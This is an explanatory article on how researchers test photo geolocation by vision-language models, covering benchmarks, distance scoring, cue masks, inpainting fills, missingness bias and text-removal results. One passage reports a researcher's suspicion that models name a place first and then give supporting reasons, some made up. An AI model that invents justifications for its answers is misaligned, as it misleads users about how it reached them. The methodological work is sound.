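# Cue-removal and inpainting experiments on photo geolocation by vision-language models

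## How photo geolocation is tested and what removing a cue can show

Photo geolocation means working out where a photo was taken using only what it shows, without any GPS coordinates stored in the file. Journalists do it to check news pictures, and players of the online game GeoGuessr do it with random scenes from Google Street View. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can now do it too. These models include chat models such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which answer in writing, and image-text matchers such as CLIP, which only score how well a picture fits a caption.

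How vision-language models locate photos is mostly unclear. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (February 2026) warns that they can locate personal photos even after the owner has removed the GPS data, and that the workings of closed commercial models are hard to determine from outside. Asking a model for its reasons is of limited help. According to a 2026 article from Georgia Tech, James Hays, a computer scientist who has worked on the problem since 2008, suspects that models recognise a place first and look for supporting evidence afterwards, some of it made up.

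In cue removal, or ablation, researchers edit photos to hide one kind of cue, run the model again, and count how many answers get worse. A cue is a visible feature that carries information about location, such as a shop sign.

### The task, and how well models do it

The model receives a photo, usually with a short instruction, and the form of its answer depends on the test. *GeoAgent* (2026) asks for the country and city of a Street View panorama. Other tests ask for latitude and longitude. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a closed list of eight areas in Greater Los Angeles. CLIP compares the photo with one sentence per area, such as "a Google Street View photo in Pasadena, Los Angeles", and the best match counts as its answer. These formats differ a lot in difficulty, since a random pick among eight areas is right one time in eight,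 while a random point on the globe almost never lands in the right city.

Bellingcat, an investigative group that routinely locates photos and videos, ran one of the more demanding recent tests. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave each model 52 photos that had never appeared online, and so could not have been in its training data, and asked for a single pair of coordinates for each. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral, the open-weight model Kimi, which anyone can download, the commercial service GeoSeer, and GeoCLIP, a specialised model that does not generate text. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models located at least 10 of the 52 photos to within one kilometre, and the top models located more than half to within 25 km.

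A few photos got no answer from some models. GeoSeer's fast version refused four and Mistral's model refused one, Kimi returned no coordinates for one, and Gemini timed out repeatedly on another. These failures matter little here, but they matter more in experiments that edit the images. If a model refuses a photo because it has a grey box in the middle, and the scorer counts refusals as wrong, the refusal looks like lost geographic skill.

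Bellingcat was responding to a claim in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published on September 10, 2026, that language models are "now approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Anthropic based the claim on a test in which models located 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos, spread across continents, without search or other tools. The median error was 37.0 km for Claude Mythos Preview, 47.2 km for Mythos 5, 181 km for Opus 5, 384 km for Sonnet 5 and 385 km for the open-weight Kimi K3.

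The human side of the comparison is weaker, as Anthropic acknowledges. No people tried these 6,000 photos. Anthropic took its human baseline from *PIGEON*, for which Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) entered their own geolocation model in 458 GeoGuessr matches. The best players there, the top 0.01%, had a median error of 151 km. They saw Street View scenes rather than holiday photos and could pan and move around, which should have helped them. But GeoGuessr makes each successive round harder, which inflates the human error. It is unclear which effect is larger.

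*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compares somewhat older models with three expert players on the same 500 GeoGuessr scenes. The experts, who also wrote down their reasoning, named the right country 90% to 97% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 91% of the time.

Postma and Ramalho agree that models have improved markedly, and say that under specific conditions models can narrow down a location faster than a person could. But they object that no model came close to reliably finding the exact spot, which investigators need. Anthropic's own results fit this quite well, since even Mythos Preview placed only 23.7% of photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. The disagreement between the two tests is more about how close a guess must be to count as "superhuman" than about what models can do.

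### The cues

Experiments sort cues into categories, and remove a whole category at a time. The usual ones, with an example of each:

- Text and signage: a pub called the Stags Head, which Mythos 5 correctly placed in Cape Town in Anthropic's test. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 got stuck on a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand.
- Road markings: long dashes along the outer edge of the road, which one of the GeoRC experts took as a mark of Norway, since Sweden's are short.
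- Vehicles and plates: the shape of a number plate.
- Vegetation: a eucalyptus forest, which within Spain and Portugal suggests Galicia or the north of Portugal.
- Architecture: white walls under a red hipped roof, typical of Spain and Portugal.
- Sky and terrain: lens-shaped clouds in a photo from the Chilean coast, which Gemini interpreted as moist wind crossing mountains.

The cloud example comes from *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), in which fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) tried six models and tools on ten of their colleagues' private photos.

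The boundaries between cue categories are partly a matter of convention. When Talreja and colleagues had a language model sort the experts' reasons into categories, they allowed up to three labels for each reason. The experts most often cited infrastructure, which includes utility poles and bollards and doesn't fit neatly into the list above. Vegetation and architecture came next. Many of the features the experts used were tiny, such as snow poles far down a road. The models' explanations tended to leave these out and focus on features that fill more of the picture.

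A model may not use the cue that a person would use to locate a photo. The Paper's fact-checkers rated a Los Angeles street scene, with a legible bus stop sign and a landmark building, as the easiest of the ten photos. It came seventh in the combined scores, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. Models can also do well with few obvious cues. For Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online*, a writer gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a photo of a nearly empty stretch of Russian road, with little to go on except trees and road markings, and all three named the country. Only editing the photo, for example by removing the trees or the markings, could begin to show which of them the models relied on.

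### Scoring a guess

For coordinates, the basic quantity is the great-circle distance between the guess and the true location, meaning the shortest path along the Earth's surface. Haas and colleagues use the haversine formula. Write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two latitudes, $u$ for the difference between them, $v$ for the difference in longitude and $r$ for the Earth's radius (about 6,371 km). The distance $d$ then follows in two steps:

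$$h = \sin^2\frac{u}{2} + \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta\,\sin^2\frac{v}{2}, \qquad d = 2r\arcsin\sqrt{h}$$

The cosines correct for the fact that lines of longitude crowd together towards the poles.

Researchers mostly summarise these distances with the median, because a few guesses on the wrong continent can greatly increase the mean. On 5,000 Street View scenes, the PIGEON model had a median error of 44 km and a mean error of 252 km.

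The other common summary is accuracy within a distance, which is the share of guesses that land within a given radius of the true location. The standard radii are 1, 25, 200, 750 and 2,500 km, which correspond roughly to street, city, region, country and continent. PIGEON placed 5.4% of the same scenes within 1 km, 40.4% within 25 km and 94.5% within 750 km. Some studies use administrative levels instead. *Pinpoint* (2026), for instance, converts the guessed coordinates into country, region and city names and checks each against the truth. The two methods can give different results, since a guess that is 10 km off but across a national border is correct at the 25 km radius and wrong at the country level.

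In cue-removal experiments, the radius within which a guess is scored as correct partly determines which cues look important. If hiding a shop's name moves a guess from the right street to the other side of the right town, the guess now counts as wrong at 1 km but still counts as correct at 25 km.

GeoGuessr's own scoring system, which gives up to 5,000 points per guess, has a similar blind spot: a miss of 500 m and a miss of 5 km earn nearly the same. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which going from 5 km to 500 m counts as much as going from 500 km to 50 km. Rankings really do depend on this sort of choice. In The Paper's test ChatGPT had a median error of only 0.39 km, yet GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao collected more GeoGuessr points, because their results were more even across the ten photos. (With ten photos and a single run, nobody should read much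 into the order.)

### Scoring an edit

Lee and colleagues define three measures that compare a model's answers before and after an edit. Two of them, the accuracy drop and retention, are calculated from accuracy, the share of photos the model gets right.

The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original images minus accuracy on the edited ones, in percentage points. The switch rate is the share of images whose predicted location changes after the edit, whether or not the original prediction was right. Retention is accuracy on the edited images divided by accuracy on the originals.

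Retention is useful for comparing models that start from different accuracies. A model that falls from 80% to 60% and one that falls from 40% to 20% both lose 20 points, but the first keeps three quarters of its accuracy and the second keeps half. In multiple-choice tests, however, random guessing can make a weaker model look more robust than it is. With eight options, a model that could see nothing and guessed at random would still score 12.5%, which would be a retention of 0.16 for the 80% model and 0.31 for the 40% model.

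When the answers are coordinates, two runs rarely give exactly the same numbers, so to calculate a switch rate the experimenter has to decide what counts as a change, such as a different country or a shift of more than 25 km. Chat models can also give different answers for the same photo across runs, and it makes sense to measure how often that happens before attributing a change to the edit.

Any edit that removes a cue also damages the picture. The usual control for this damage is a matched random mask, which removes the same number of pixels from random places. Lee and colleagues generate one for every cue mask.

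### A worked example

Take 100 photos with legible text in them. The model gets 60 right. An experimenter removes the text, and the model now gets 45 right. Seventeen photos have gone from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Another 6 have moved from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer. With a matched random mask in place of the text removal, the model gets 56 right. (All of these numbers are invented.)

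| | Right after text removal | Wrong after text removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 43 | 17 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Removing the text lowers accuracy by 60 − 45 = 15 points, which is also 17 losses minus 2 gains. Masking random patches lowers it by 60 − 56 = 4 points. Subtracting those 4 points leaves 11 as a rough estimate of the text's contribution. The estimate is rough because random patches can cover other cues, and because the fill (whatever replaces the removed region) can itself mislead the model.

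The switch rate is (17 + 2 + 6) / 100 = 25%, well above the 15-point drop in accuracy, because the 6 photos that went from wrong to wrong don't affect accuracy and the 2 gains cancel 2 of the losses. With 17 losses and 17 gains, accuracy would not drop at all, even though at least a third of the answers had changed. Gains may also be real effects rather than noise. The Stags Head sign led two models towards the wrong country, and hiding it might well have improved their guesses. Retention is 45/60 = 0.75, against 56/60 = 0.93 for the random mask.

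Because the same photos appear in both conditions, the appropriate way to check whether chance could explain the 15-point drop is a paired test, and the standard one is McNemar's. It uses only the photos whose result changed, which here are the 17 that turned wrong and the 2 that turned right. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, calls these discordant pairs. The 43 photos that stayed right and the 38 that stayed wrong don't help show whether the edit raises or lowers accuracy. If the edit had no overall effect on correctness, each of the 19 discordant photos would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as lopsided as 17 to 2 would occur about 7 times in 10,000.

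That calculation is the exact version of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too conservative and recommended a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here mid-p gives about 4 in 10,000. Ignoring the pairing and treating 60 out of 100 and 45 out of 100 as results from two separate sets of photos would give about 3 in 100.

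None of this tests the 11-point difference between text removal and the random mask. That test requires comparing the two conditions photo by photo, and the totals of 45 and 56 are not enough. If the model located 11 photos correctly under the random mask but not without text, and none the other way round, chance would be a poor explanation. If the split were 25 to 14, the difference would still be 11 points, but it would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

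### Needed and enough

If the 11 points are real, they show that the model needed the text to locate some of the photos correctly, but not that it could have located them from the text alone.

Research on image classifiers, which label the object in a picture, has made this distinction precise. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) defines the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In a photo of several seals, a small patch showing part of one seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence in "seal". Preventing that label required removing a much larger region, because it had to include all the evidence for seals. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls a set of pixels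 complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller part of it is both.

The Georgia Tech article describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, located a photo of a road. The house, with its red hipped roof, suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed the location to northern Portugal or Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly chose Galicia.

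If only the signposts were removed, Casapu could not choose between Galicia and northern Portugal. The signposts were necessary but not sufficient, since flat signposts alone could be anywhere in Spain. If only the house were removed, the answer would probably stay the same, because the trees and signposts already lead to Galicia. A cue-removal experiment on this photo would then give the architecture a score of zero, even though it carried information and the reasoning started from it.

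A small drop in accuracy after a cue is removed is weak evidence that the model cannot use that cue, because the model may be using other cues in its place. The removed cue might even be enough by itself to locate most of the photos. Testing this requires a different edit, such as hiding everything else in the photo or adding the cue to a photo from another place.

Even need comes in degrees, and counting right answers records only the cases where the answer flips. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), another study of image classifiers, measures the effect of a cue $q$ on the score $z_c$ that the model gives to its original answer $c$:

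$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\backslash q})$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x^{\backslash q}$ is the same image without the cue. If hiding the trees lowers the score for Spain from 9 to 6, and Portugal stays at 4, the model was using the trees. The answer is still Spain, so the accuracy drop and the switch rate are both zero. CLIP produces such scores for every option. With a chat model, the experimenter often has only the written answer, so this partial reliance goes uncounted.

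## How cue regions are found and filled, and what the edit itself changes

To remove a cue, the experimenter chooses a cue category, finds the pixels that belong to it in each photo, fills them with something else, and gives the edited photo to the model with the same instruction used for the original. Filling causes most of the problems because every pixel must have some colour, and the model responds to the replacement colours too.

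The choice of category depends partly on what an edit can remove without wrecking the photo. Lee and colleagues left out roads and buildings because inpainting such large areas could change the geometry of the scene. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, measured how descriptions of everyday scenes change when one object is removed. They excluded sky, sea and ground, and discarded any region covering more than 30% of the picture. Lee and colleagues do remove the sky, so the two studies set different limits. Large cues such as buildings are the hardest to test, although expert GeoGuessr players often cite architecture.

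Another approach is to let a model pick the cue in each photo. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this in a tool that edits photos to protect their owners' privacy. OpenAI's model o3 lists the visible cues, and the tool edits the one with the best score. The edited cue may be a shop sign in one photo and a road marking in the next, so the results are hard to compare with those for a fixed category of cue.

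### Finding the pixels

This step produces a mask, a black-and-white image of the same size as the photo that marks the pixels to replace. Experimenters use several kinds of tool:

- Text detectors look for regions that resemble writing, whether or not anyone could read it. Lee and colleagues use one called CRAFT.
- Object detectors draw a rectangle around each object from a fixed list. Lee and colleagues find vehicles with YOLOv8n, which learned its categories from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photos with 80 kinds of object.
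- Segmentation models assign a category to every pixel, so the mask follows the outline of a tree instead of boxing it in. SegFormer does this for vegetation and sky in the Los Angeles study.
- Text-prompted segmentation accepts a written description. The experimenter can ask for "bollard", which is not among the 80 MS-COCO categories, and get a mask. Xu and colleagues use GroundedSAM for this, and Wen and colleagues use SAM3.

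Human annotators mostly correct what the software produces. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) erases cars and pedestrians from driving footage. A detector finds the object from a written phrase, a segmentation model outlines it to make a mask, a video model carries the mask through the later frames, and people repair the masks by hand.

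Raw masks usually need cleaning. Wen and colleagues delete duplicates that overlap by more than 95% and merge masks with the same label that lie less than 30 pixels apart. They then widen each mask with a 24-by-24-pixel window, which moves its edge outwards by about 12 pixels, so that no thin rim of the object remains.

### Filling the hole

The simplest fill is a solid patch of black, white or the dataset's average colour. It removes all detail inside the mask, but it has a hard edge and looks unlike anything in an ordinary street.

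Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance $d$ gets a weight proportional to

$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},$$

so the value of $\sigma$ decides how much detail survives. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, used $\sigma = 10$ and found that they could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photo showed. The colours of a street sign would survive such a blur even if the letters did not. Xu and colleagues report $\sigma = 0.1$ for their blur. If that figure is in pixels, even a directly adjacent pixel gets a relative weight of $e^{-50}$, and the "blurred" sign is practically identical to the original. They give the same figure for the noise in another test, so it may be a slip or refer to a different unit. Until someone clears this up, a small effect of their blur is hard to interpret.

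Telea inpainting, which Alexandru Telea published in 2004, spreads colours inwards from the edge of the hole. It estimates a missing pixel $p$ from the known pixels $q$ close to it:

$$I(p) = \frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,\bigl[I(q) + \nabla I(q)\cdot(p-q)\bigr]}{\sum_q w(p,q)}$$

$I$ is the brightness in one colour channel and $\nabla I(q)$ is its slope at $q$, so the method continues a gradient instead of just copying a colour. The weight $w$ is larger for pixels that are close to $p$ and lie along the direction in which the fill advances. Once $p$ has a value, it counts as known and the edge of the hole moves inward. The method removes a small sign on a plain wall almost completely, but it turns a lorry into a smear because it has no model of what a street looks like and cannot draw the shops behind the lorry.

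Diffusion inpainting can fill the hole with brickwork, windows, people or lettering that never existed. The hole starts as random noise, which the model has learned to turn into a picture over many small steps, guided by the surrounding pixels and often by a written instruction. Xu and colleagues run FLUX.1 Fill for 50 steps, which takes about 25 seconds per edit on a data-centre GPU.

Some image generators edit by instruction and have no strict mask. Wen and colleagues tint the object red and ask Google's Nano Banana 2 to remove only what is under the tint, but the model can still change other parts of the picture.

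CLIP gives the same scores for the same image, so one query after the edit is enough. Chat models can give different answers for the same image, so Wen and colleagues collect five descriptions of every image, edited or not.

### Cues that survive the edit

If the detector misses some cues, the measured drop in accuracy will be too small. For example, when removing text from a street scene in Lyon, it might find the bakery's sign and the street plaque but miss a phone number beginning with +33 on the door of a van. The model can still answer France from the phone number, so text appears not to matter.

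Resolution affects how serious this is. Lee and colleagues shrink every photo to 224 by 224 pixels for CLIP, which makes the phone number too blurry to read. Xu and colleagues' example photo is 2,048 by 1,536 pixels, and a chat model that receives it at full size may well be able to read what the detector missed.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how often removal fails. Its automatic pipeline deletes one object from each photo, then tests whether eight open-weight models mention that object when they explain their answers. A manual check of 141 random examples found a correct edit and description in 124 of them (87.9%). Three people also checked 60 image pairs, and in 93.3% of their judgments the intended object was gone. These pairs had already passed automatic filters, which kept only 2,841 of 8,000 candidates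 from one dataset and 2,466 of 6,000 from the other.

One of those filters is a second detector pass. The software marks every pixel that changed between the original and the edited image ($M_{\text{actual}}$), has another detector locate the object from its description ($M_{\text{desc}}$), and computes

$$\text{Consensus} = \frac{|M_{\text{actual}} \cap M_{\text{desc}}|}{|M_{\text{actual}}|}.$$

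The check rejects the pair if less than half of the changed area lies on the object. This catches edits that erased the wrong thing but not incomplete ones, since an edit that erases the left half of a sign and changes nothing else scores a perfect 1. To find leftovers, the experimenter has to run a detector on the edited photo. It should be a different detector from the one that made the mask, which would probably miss the same object again. Even if the second detector finds nothing, the photo may still contain cues that both detectors missed.

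### Outlines, shadows and reflections

A cue can remain recognisable by its outline after its pixels are removed. A white octagon on a pole still looks like a stop sign, and a tree-shaped hole with a thin trunk and a tuft at the top still looks like a palm.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the shape of the removed region can reveal about an image's class. They removed pixels from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and chose the pixels using attribution methods, which score how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's answer. They then trained a new classifier on the masks alone, which show where pixels were removed but contain no image content. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that had the full pictures.

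They also show why the fill matters here. Let $C$ be the correct answer, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the edited image, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is everything the edited image reveals about the answer. On the right, $I(C;x'\mid M)$ is the quantity the experimenter wants, which is what the surviving pixels add once the mask is known. $I(C;M)$ is what the outline alone reveals, and $I(C;M\mid x')$ is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the edited image. With a solid patch, the mask is visible in the image, so this last term is zero and the left side includes all of the outline's information. With a fill that blends in perfectly, the last two terms nearly cancel.

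A geolocation model would probably get far less than 80% from outlines. The attribution methods started from a classifier's own predictions, so their masks could encode the class unusually well, and the new classifier had trained on thousands of such masks. A chat model has had no such training. Masks do carry some information about place, though. In the Los Angeles study, the share of the image they covered differed between areas for all four cue categories.

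Rong and colleagues' remedy is to fill the removed pixels so that they blend in with their surroundings. Each missing pixel becomes the weighted mean of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four direct ones and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, plus a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves for all of them together. They tested this by ranking eight attribution methods twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once the least important, which should give similar rankings. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with the blended fill. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that the debiased method still has a bias connected with how blurry the attribution maps are.

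Filling the masked region does not remove traces of the object outside it, such as a palm's shadow on the pavement or a shop sign's reflection in the window of a parked car. Manalu and colleagues describe an edit that removed a vehicle but left the red glare of its tail lights. They asked five people to rate three removal tools on a five-point scale. ObjectClear, which also erases shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61, against 3.65 for RORem and 3.40 for DiffuEraser. The gap was widest on the question about these traces, where the scores were 4.67, 3.44 and 3.21.

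### Damage beyond the cue

Edits can also remove too much. A rectangle around a parked van may also cover a bollard and a stretch of yellow kerb line. If the model then gets the country wrong, researchers will attribute the error to the van's removal. This overstates the accuracy drop caused by removing the van, at least when the extra pixels were useful.

A careful mask helps keep other objects intact. When Jain and colleagues removed people from photos, they removed only the pixels inside a "person" rectangle that were outside every other object's rectangle. For a street scene, the equivalent would be to leave bollards and kerbs out of the mask when erasing a van.

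Image editors that work from instructions can change any part of a photo. In a small trial, Xu and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to hide a photo's location without telling it what to edit. It altered unrelated parts of the scene and left some of the location cues in place. Changes outside the mask can be correct, though. In one of Wen and colleagues' scenes, removing a television also removed the pink glow of its LED light from the wall. Leaving the glow would have revealed that a television had been there.

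Wen and colleagues measured these changes as the average squared difference between the original and edited images outside the widened mask. Across 1,306 edited images, mask size correlated only weakly (−0.166) with the similarity of the rest of the picture. That is reassuring for their study of object size, but such an average is too coarse for geolocation. If the editor turns a yellow number plate white in a photo of three million pixels, the average hardly changes, even though the plate may have been the best clue to the country.

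### Content that the fill brings in

A diffusion model might replace the sign on a Warsaw pharmacy with an awning and a shop window typical of an American suburb. If the geolocation model then answered "United States" because of the awning, the result would wrongly suggest that it had needed the Polish text.

Plain fills can be misleading too. Many German residents had Google blur their homes on Street View, so a blurred house front is a clue that the photo is from Germany. A grey rectangle at the right height could be mistaken for a garage door.

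In *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?*, Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) tested how generated fills affect captions. They covered the centre of each image, filled it in with three versions of Stable Diffusion, and gave both the original and the filled image to captioning models. In the captions, a man in a blue shirt became a woman in a blue shirt, and a tennis player's blue shorts became black. The captions degraded less when the fill was closer to the original pixels. In a separate image encoder, attention shifted most in the refilled region and in the later layers.

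Two features of this test limit how far its results apply to street scenes. First, the masks covered the centre of the photo, where the main subject often is, so Stable Diffusion often had to generate the thing the caption described. When a sign is removed from a brick wall, the surrounding wall gives the model much more information about what to fill in. Second, hard-edged masks did more harm than masks with a soft blur, but this may just be because a soft mask leaves some of the original visible to the inpainting model and so removes less.

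Invented content does not always lower accuracy. An inpainting model trained on many photos of Tokyo might replace an erased sign with another Japanese-looking one. The geolocation model would then give the same answer, and the experimenter would conclude that the model had not needed the sign.

### How much of a drop the fill alone can cause

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary image classification. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos. The classifier was right on 76.68% of clean photos. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in every photo with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New copies of the classifier, trained from scratch on photos edited in the same way, reached 63.53%.

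Retraining recovered all but about 13 of the 76 points the original classifier had lost, so most of the information needed to classify the photos was still there. The original classifier could not use it because its training had not included such images.

A test with artificial data shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Only 4 of 16 features carried any information, and Hooker and colleagues removed the other 12 first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone.

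Retraining does not solve the problem for geolocation. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained model is not the one being studied. A model trained only on photos without signs will learn to rely on trees, and its accuracy may hold up even though the original model depended on signs. Accuracy may also stay level until every feature that carries the same information has been removed. Nobody outside the company that makes a closed chat model can retrain it.

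Jain and colleagues call this kind of distortion missingness bias. When they blacked out square patches of ImageNet photos, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes that resemble the patches, such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". A photo of a flatworm was classified as a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, most of the new predictions had little to do with what was left. Filling the patches with average colours or random noise gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias but leaked some of the content it was meant to remove.

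Vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches called tokens and process them as a set, did much better. The experimenter can drop the tokens of the unwanted region instead of filling it. Even with black patches, a transformer was less biased than ResNet-50. The version of CLIP in the Los Angeles study uses a vision transformer, so the ResNet-50 results probably overstate the problem there. However, dropping tokens requires access to the model's internals, and users of a closed chat model can only send it a complete picture.

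Transformers are not immune either. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a transformer that detects brain tumours. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan, its answer changed from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still in plain view. They quantify the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after masking. If $p_c$ is the share of clean images that get answer $c$, and $p'_c$ the share of masked ones, the bias is

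$$\sum_c p'_c \ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}.$$

The measure is zero if the shares stay the same. If a model's guesses were split evenly between Spain and Portugal and random masks moved them to 80% Spain and 20% Portugal, it would be about 0.19. It would be easy to report in geolocation experiments because it needs only the model's answers. It misses changes that cancel out, for example when ten photos move from Spain to Portugal and ten others move the opposite way.

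Sridhar and colleagues find that the severity of the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is missing, which affects any comparison between cue categories. Sky and vegetation usually fill far more of a street scene than text does, so removing them may cause a larger drop even if the model relies on them no more than on text. The researchers' solution is a small correction to the model's output scores, fitted on pairs of clean and masked images. It could work for CLIP, but chat models often don't provide the scores it needs. Replacing the missing pixels with average values gave inconsistent results.

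### Control edits

The matched random mask controls for the amount of area removed, but equal pixel counts are not enough. Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures. If the random mask consists of scattered single pixels, a fill that averages the neighbours will restore nearly all of them, but it cannot restore one compact hole of the same total area. The control then appears harmless, and damage that any large hole would have done is attributed to the cue. Moving the cue's own mask to another part of the photo would be a fairer comparison, although like any random mask it may cover a different cue and make the control drop too large. Lee and colleagues warn against reading their results as a causal ranking of cues, and ask for better-matched masks and other fills in future work.

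Editing a region that should not matter, such as bare asphalt, avoids this if the experimenter can be sure that the region is irrelevant. Xu and colleagues come close to such a control when they edit the cue that their tool ranks lowest, which still lowered o3's city-level accuracy from 28.64% to 20.63%. This 8-point drop does not isolate the effect of editing, because the ranking score gives a weight of 0.8 to smallness and only 0.2 to estimated relevance, so the lowest-ranked cue is often just a large one. The tool also makes three different edits and keeps the one that moves o3's guess furthest.

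*Counterfactual Tests* uses a cleaner design, which it calls a no-op edit. The same image editor processes the same photo, with instructions to change nothing. Qwen3.5-9B was given 500 photos, each paired with a sentence, and had to decide whether the photo supported the sentence, contradicted it or did neither. Its answer changed in 3.6% of cases after a no-op edit and in 9.4% after an object was removed. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the figures were 8.0% and 13.8%.

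Removal therefore had its own effect of about 6 points in both settings. But a no-op edit could account for more than a third of the changes in the first setting and more than half in the second. Some of the 8.0% may be ordinary variation in the model's reasoning, which a second run on the untouched photo would reveal. A no-op edit also doesn't fill a hole, so it cannot show what happens when the editor adds a new object, such as an awning.

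Filling the same mask in several ways helps separate a cue's effect from artefacts of the fill. Wen and colleagues recreated all 1,306 edited images with MAT, an older inpainting model that works on a different principle from Nano Banana 2 and sometimes leaves visible traces. They then repeated the main tests on all 19 models and again found that models give more weight than people do to large and central objects. An effect that disappears when the fill changes was probably an artefact, but one that persists may still come from the mask, because both fills used the same one.

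### Inspection and refusals

Human inspection catches obvious failures, but the result depends on what people are asked to look for. Wen and colleagues had 14 people check their images, two per image, but asked only whether the marked object was gone. They did not ask whether anything new had appeared, so this check cannot support their claim that neither models nor people noticed artefacts.

Xu and colleagues asked twenty volunteers to label photos as natural or unnatural. The volunteers called 85.4% of the edited photos natural, against 98.1% of the originals. They had been told to ignore geographic correctness, so a flawlessly rendered American awning in Warsaw would have counted as natural. Automatic quality scores are even less useful for judging the edits. On NIQE, photos with a cue removed scored better than the untouched originals, with medians of 2.56 and 3.34 (lower is better).

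Excluding failed edits also changes the sample. Manalu and colleagues exclude a scene if the object is still visible, if a trace reveals it, or if the fill looks wrong. This check is sensible, but signs on plain walls will pass it more often than signs half hidden by ivy, so the results apply mainly to photos that are easy to edit.

Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers because how they are treated changes the measured drop in accuracy. In the invented example of 100 photos, removing the text cut the correct answers from 60 to 45. Suppose 10 of the 55 failures were refusals or answers without a usable location. Counting them as wrong gives a drop of 15 points, while leaving them out gives 45 right out of 90, or 50%, and a drop of 10 points. Xu and colleagues mark city and street results as not available where heavily distorted images produced answers they could not parse.

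Excluding refusals is not always right. A model may refuse because it cannot identify the city without the sign, and dropping that photo would hide the effect the experiment is meant to measure. Someone has to read the refusals to separate these from objections to the edit itself, and a short refusal may not include a reason.

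## Removing readable text from photos

Text is often the easiest cue to use, because a legible street name can identify a location when trees and roofs are not enough. Several studies have measured how well vision-language models locate photos without it. OpenAI's o3 lost almost half of its correct answers in one study and almost none in another. Most of that difference must come from which photos the researchers used and how much text they hid.

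### Street scenes worldwide and places in the United States

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, introduced a benchmark called IMAGEO-Bench and used two of its three sets of photos to test the effect of text. One set has 6,152 street scenes from 396 cities in 123 countries, which come from the crowdsourced services Mapillary and KartaView. Just over half are from Europe, and almost nine in ten look forwards or backwards along the road, where traffic signs tend to face the camera. The other set has 2,929 photos that Google Maps users posted of restaurants, hotels, parks and other points of interest in all 50 US states and the District of Columbia. (The benchmark also has 220 of the researchers' own photos, which played no part in this experiment.)

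| Photos | Model | City accuracy with text | City accuracy without text | Share of correct answers lost | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | o3 | 46.6% | 24.0% | 48% | 3.7 → 186.9 km |
| Street scenes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8% | 21.0% | 57% | 2.6 → 110.6 km |
| US places | o3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 28% | 192.3 → 248.7 km |
| US places | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% | 21.4% | 23% | 146.3 → 167.1 km |

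The drop on street scenes was 22–28 percentage points, though Li, Yu and colleagues describe it as 22–28%. The relative loss, which is 1 minus the retention, was about twice as large. On the US photos, the drop was 7.2 points for o3 and 6.4 for Gemini.

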